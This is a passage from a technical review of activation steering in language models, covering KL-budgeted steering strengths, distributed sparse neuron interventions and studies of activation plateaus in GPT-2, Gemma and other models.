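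Other experiments used the strength given directly by the KL formula. With a budget of 0.1 in the grid, the measured divergence averaged 0.097. The formula was less reliable for LoRA, which was included for comparison and changes weights instead of activations. Its divergence averaged 0.138 and varied widely because one direction had almost no local curvature, and the formula gives a very large α when qᵀFq is close to zero.

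Vectors that each stay within a divergence budget can exceed it when added together. The three chess vectors had a budget of 0.1 each, but together they produced a divergence of 0.69. The quadratic estimate of the total is 0.3 if the vectors affect the output in unrelated ways and 0.9 if they all have the same effect. Their effects therefore seem to overlap considerably, which may also be why each tactic gained about twice as much when all three were active.

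### Ranking neurons to steer

*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) steers a small set of neurons spread over many layers to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, when the prompt contains only the word and no examples. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the individual entries of the attention heads' outputs, of which Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016.

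For each neuron, they subtract its average activation on prompts with no worked examples from its average on prompts with ten. They multiply this difference by the gradient of the correct answer's logit, averaged over the prompts without examples, and select the n neurons with the largest positive products. The estimate resembles attribution patching, but the intervention adds the same amount to a neuron's activation on every prompt, whereas a patch replaces the activation with a fixed value.

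Ernst and colleagues modify gradients using rules similar to RelP's. One rule halves the gradient through each factor of a product, such as attention weights multiplied by values. For the AND gate under noising, this makes the estimates for A and B add up to their joint effect. But if only A changes, the ordinary estimate is exact and the halved one is too small. The rule can also change the ranking, because it quarters the estimate for an effect that passes through two products but doesn't reduce the estimate for one that reaches the output directly.

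The simplest version of the intervention multiplies the activation differences by a single strength and adds them to all the selected neurons at the last token. The full method starts with the selected neurons, then repeatedly recomputes the gradient with the current interventions in place, adjusts each neuron's strength separately, and replaces some neurons with others.

Recomputing the gradient after each intervention captures some of the interactions between them. Suppose a network makes two copies of x = 3 and multiplies them. One intervention adds 1 to x before the copying, and another adds 1 to one of the copies. Their linear estimates are 6 and 3, for a total estimated gain of 9, but applying both raises the output from 9 to 20, a gain of 11. Recomputing the gradient with the second intervention in place raises the estimate for the first to 7 and the total to 10.

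To test the predictions, Ernst and colleagues sampled neurons from the 16 with the largest predicted effects on the translation task in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of them lowered the correct answer's logit, although the estimate had predicted an increase. The effects were also nonlinear in the intervention's strength, and the best strength differed between neurons. A researcher who verified the neurons after screening them would have dropped the harmful ones. The simplest version of the intervention skips verification, so the harmful neurons stay in the set and counteract the others.

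The table gives the average accuracy with 64 neurons on six tasks where the answer appears in the prompt and six where it doesn't. Without steering, accuracy was between 1% and 28%.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary gradients | Modified gradients | Modified gradients, then refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not in prompt, Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Answer not in prompt, Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 53% | 87% |
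| Answer not in prompt, Gemma 3 4B | 74% | 72% | 86% |
| Answer in prompt, Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 73% | 98% |
| Answer in prompt, Qwen 3 8B | 51% | 65% | 98% |
| Answer in prompt, Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 74% | 96% |

Ernst and colleagues write that the modified gradients and the refinement both contribute consistently. The table supports this only for the refinement, which raised accuracy by 14 to 34 percentage points. Modified gradients did better than ordinary ones in three rows and worse in the other three, and the averages were 67% and 64%. With several thousand neurons, the averages were 84% and 80%. Because the refinement changes the strengths as well as the choice of neurons, these results don't show how many of the original neurons were bad choices.

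The best depth for steering also varied. In an experiment on open-ended writing with Gemma-2-9B, the method selected almost no neurons in the first third of the model. But in the chess networks, steering at the first of six blocks gave a gain of 0.417, compared with 0.152 at the last.

### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that a small push can hardly affect a model's output, which then changes quickly as the push grows. They rotated the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence from the original prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The flat region around the original activation is called an *activation plateau*.

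The slope of the KL divergence is always zero at the start, so some flatness is unavoidable with this measure. But when Heimersheim and Mendel started from artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately, so the plateaus weren't just a result of how they measured the output.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation in a straight line between its values on two prompts that differed only in the last word. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply and then levelled off. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. The transitions were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random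 weights responded almost linearly.

A gradient computed on a plateau can greatly understate the effect of a strong push. Suppose pushing in direction P raises the utility by 0.2 per unit of strength, while pushing in direction Q with strength t raises it by σ(10t − 5) − σ(−5), where σ is the sigmoid function.

| Strength t | Exact effect of P | Linear estimate for Q | Exact effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
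| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 0.987 |

The gradient always ranks P above Q, but P is the better choice only at strengths below about 0.2. At full strength, Q has almost five times the effect of P, and the linear estimate for Q is about 15 times too small. The better choice therefore depends on the strength, which is another reason to test at the intended strength.

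The KL formula for α has a similar problem. Curvature can be very low on a plateau, so the formula may give a step that goes well past the plateau's edge, where the output changes much more than the budget allows. Poupart and colleagues suggest measuring the divergence at the calculated strength and reducing the step if the divergence is too high.

### Later work on plateaus

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) measured how strongly the outputs of the MLPs in GPT-2 Large respond to small changes in their inputs. The response was weak on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary between them. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus.

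The plateaus also became flatter, and the boundary sharper, with more layers between the push and the measurement. A gradient should therefore predict the effect of a strong push better near the end of the model than near the start, though the experiments didn't test this directly. When Janiak and colleagues changed activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother than after the first layer but still had a clear jump, so steering late doesn't remove the problem.

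Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse features and found that these lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. A model may therefore respond differently to steering if a researcher first replaces its activation with one built from features.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a push towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than a push in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which used a better choice of random directions, suggested that much of the difference might come from how the original directions were chosen.

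In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in all six models they tested, which had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. These included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. They then compared pushes along single directions, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she", with pushes along mixtures of two directions.

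If the lengths of the push along two directions, each divided by the length needed to leave the plateau in that direction alone, are u and v, the edge of the plateau fits the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

With p = 2, a mixture of two directions is as effective as either direction alone. A quadratic estimate like the one for KL predicts this value if the two directions don't interact. For directions based on a concept, the median p was 2.30, so an even mixture has to be about 5% longer than a push in a single direction to have the same effect. For differences between randomly paired activations, the median was 2.02.

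Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that models correct small errors in their activations while still responding to meaningful directions. They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a tendency to move unusual activations back towards the ones the model normally produces. In either case, the 5% difference is small compared with the distance to the edge of the plateau, and a gradient at the starting point doesn't measure that distance.
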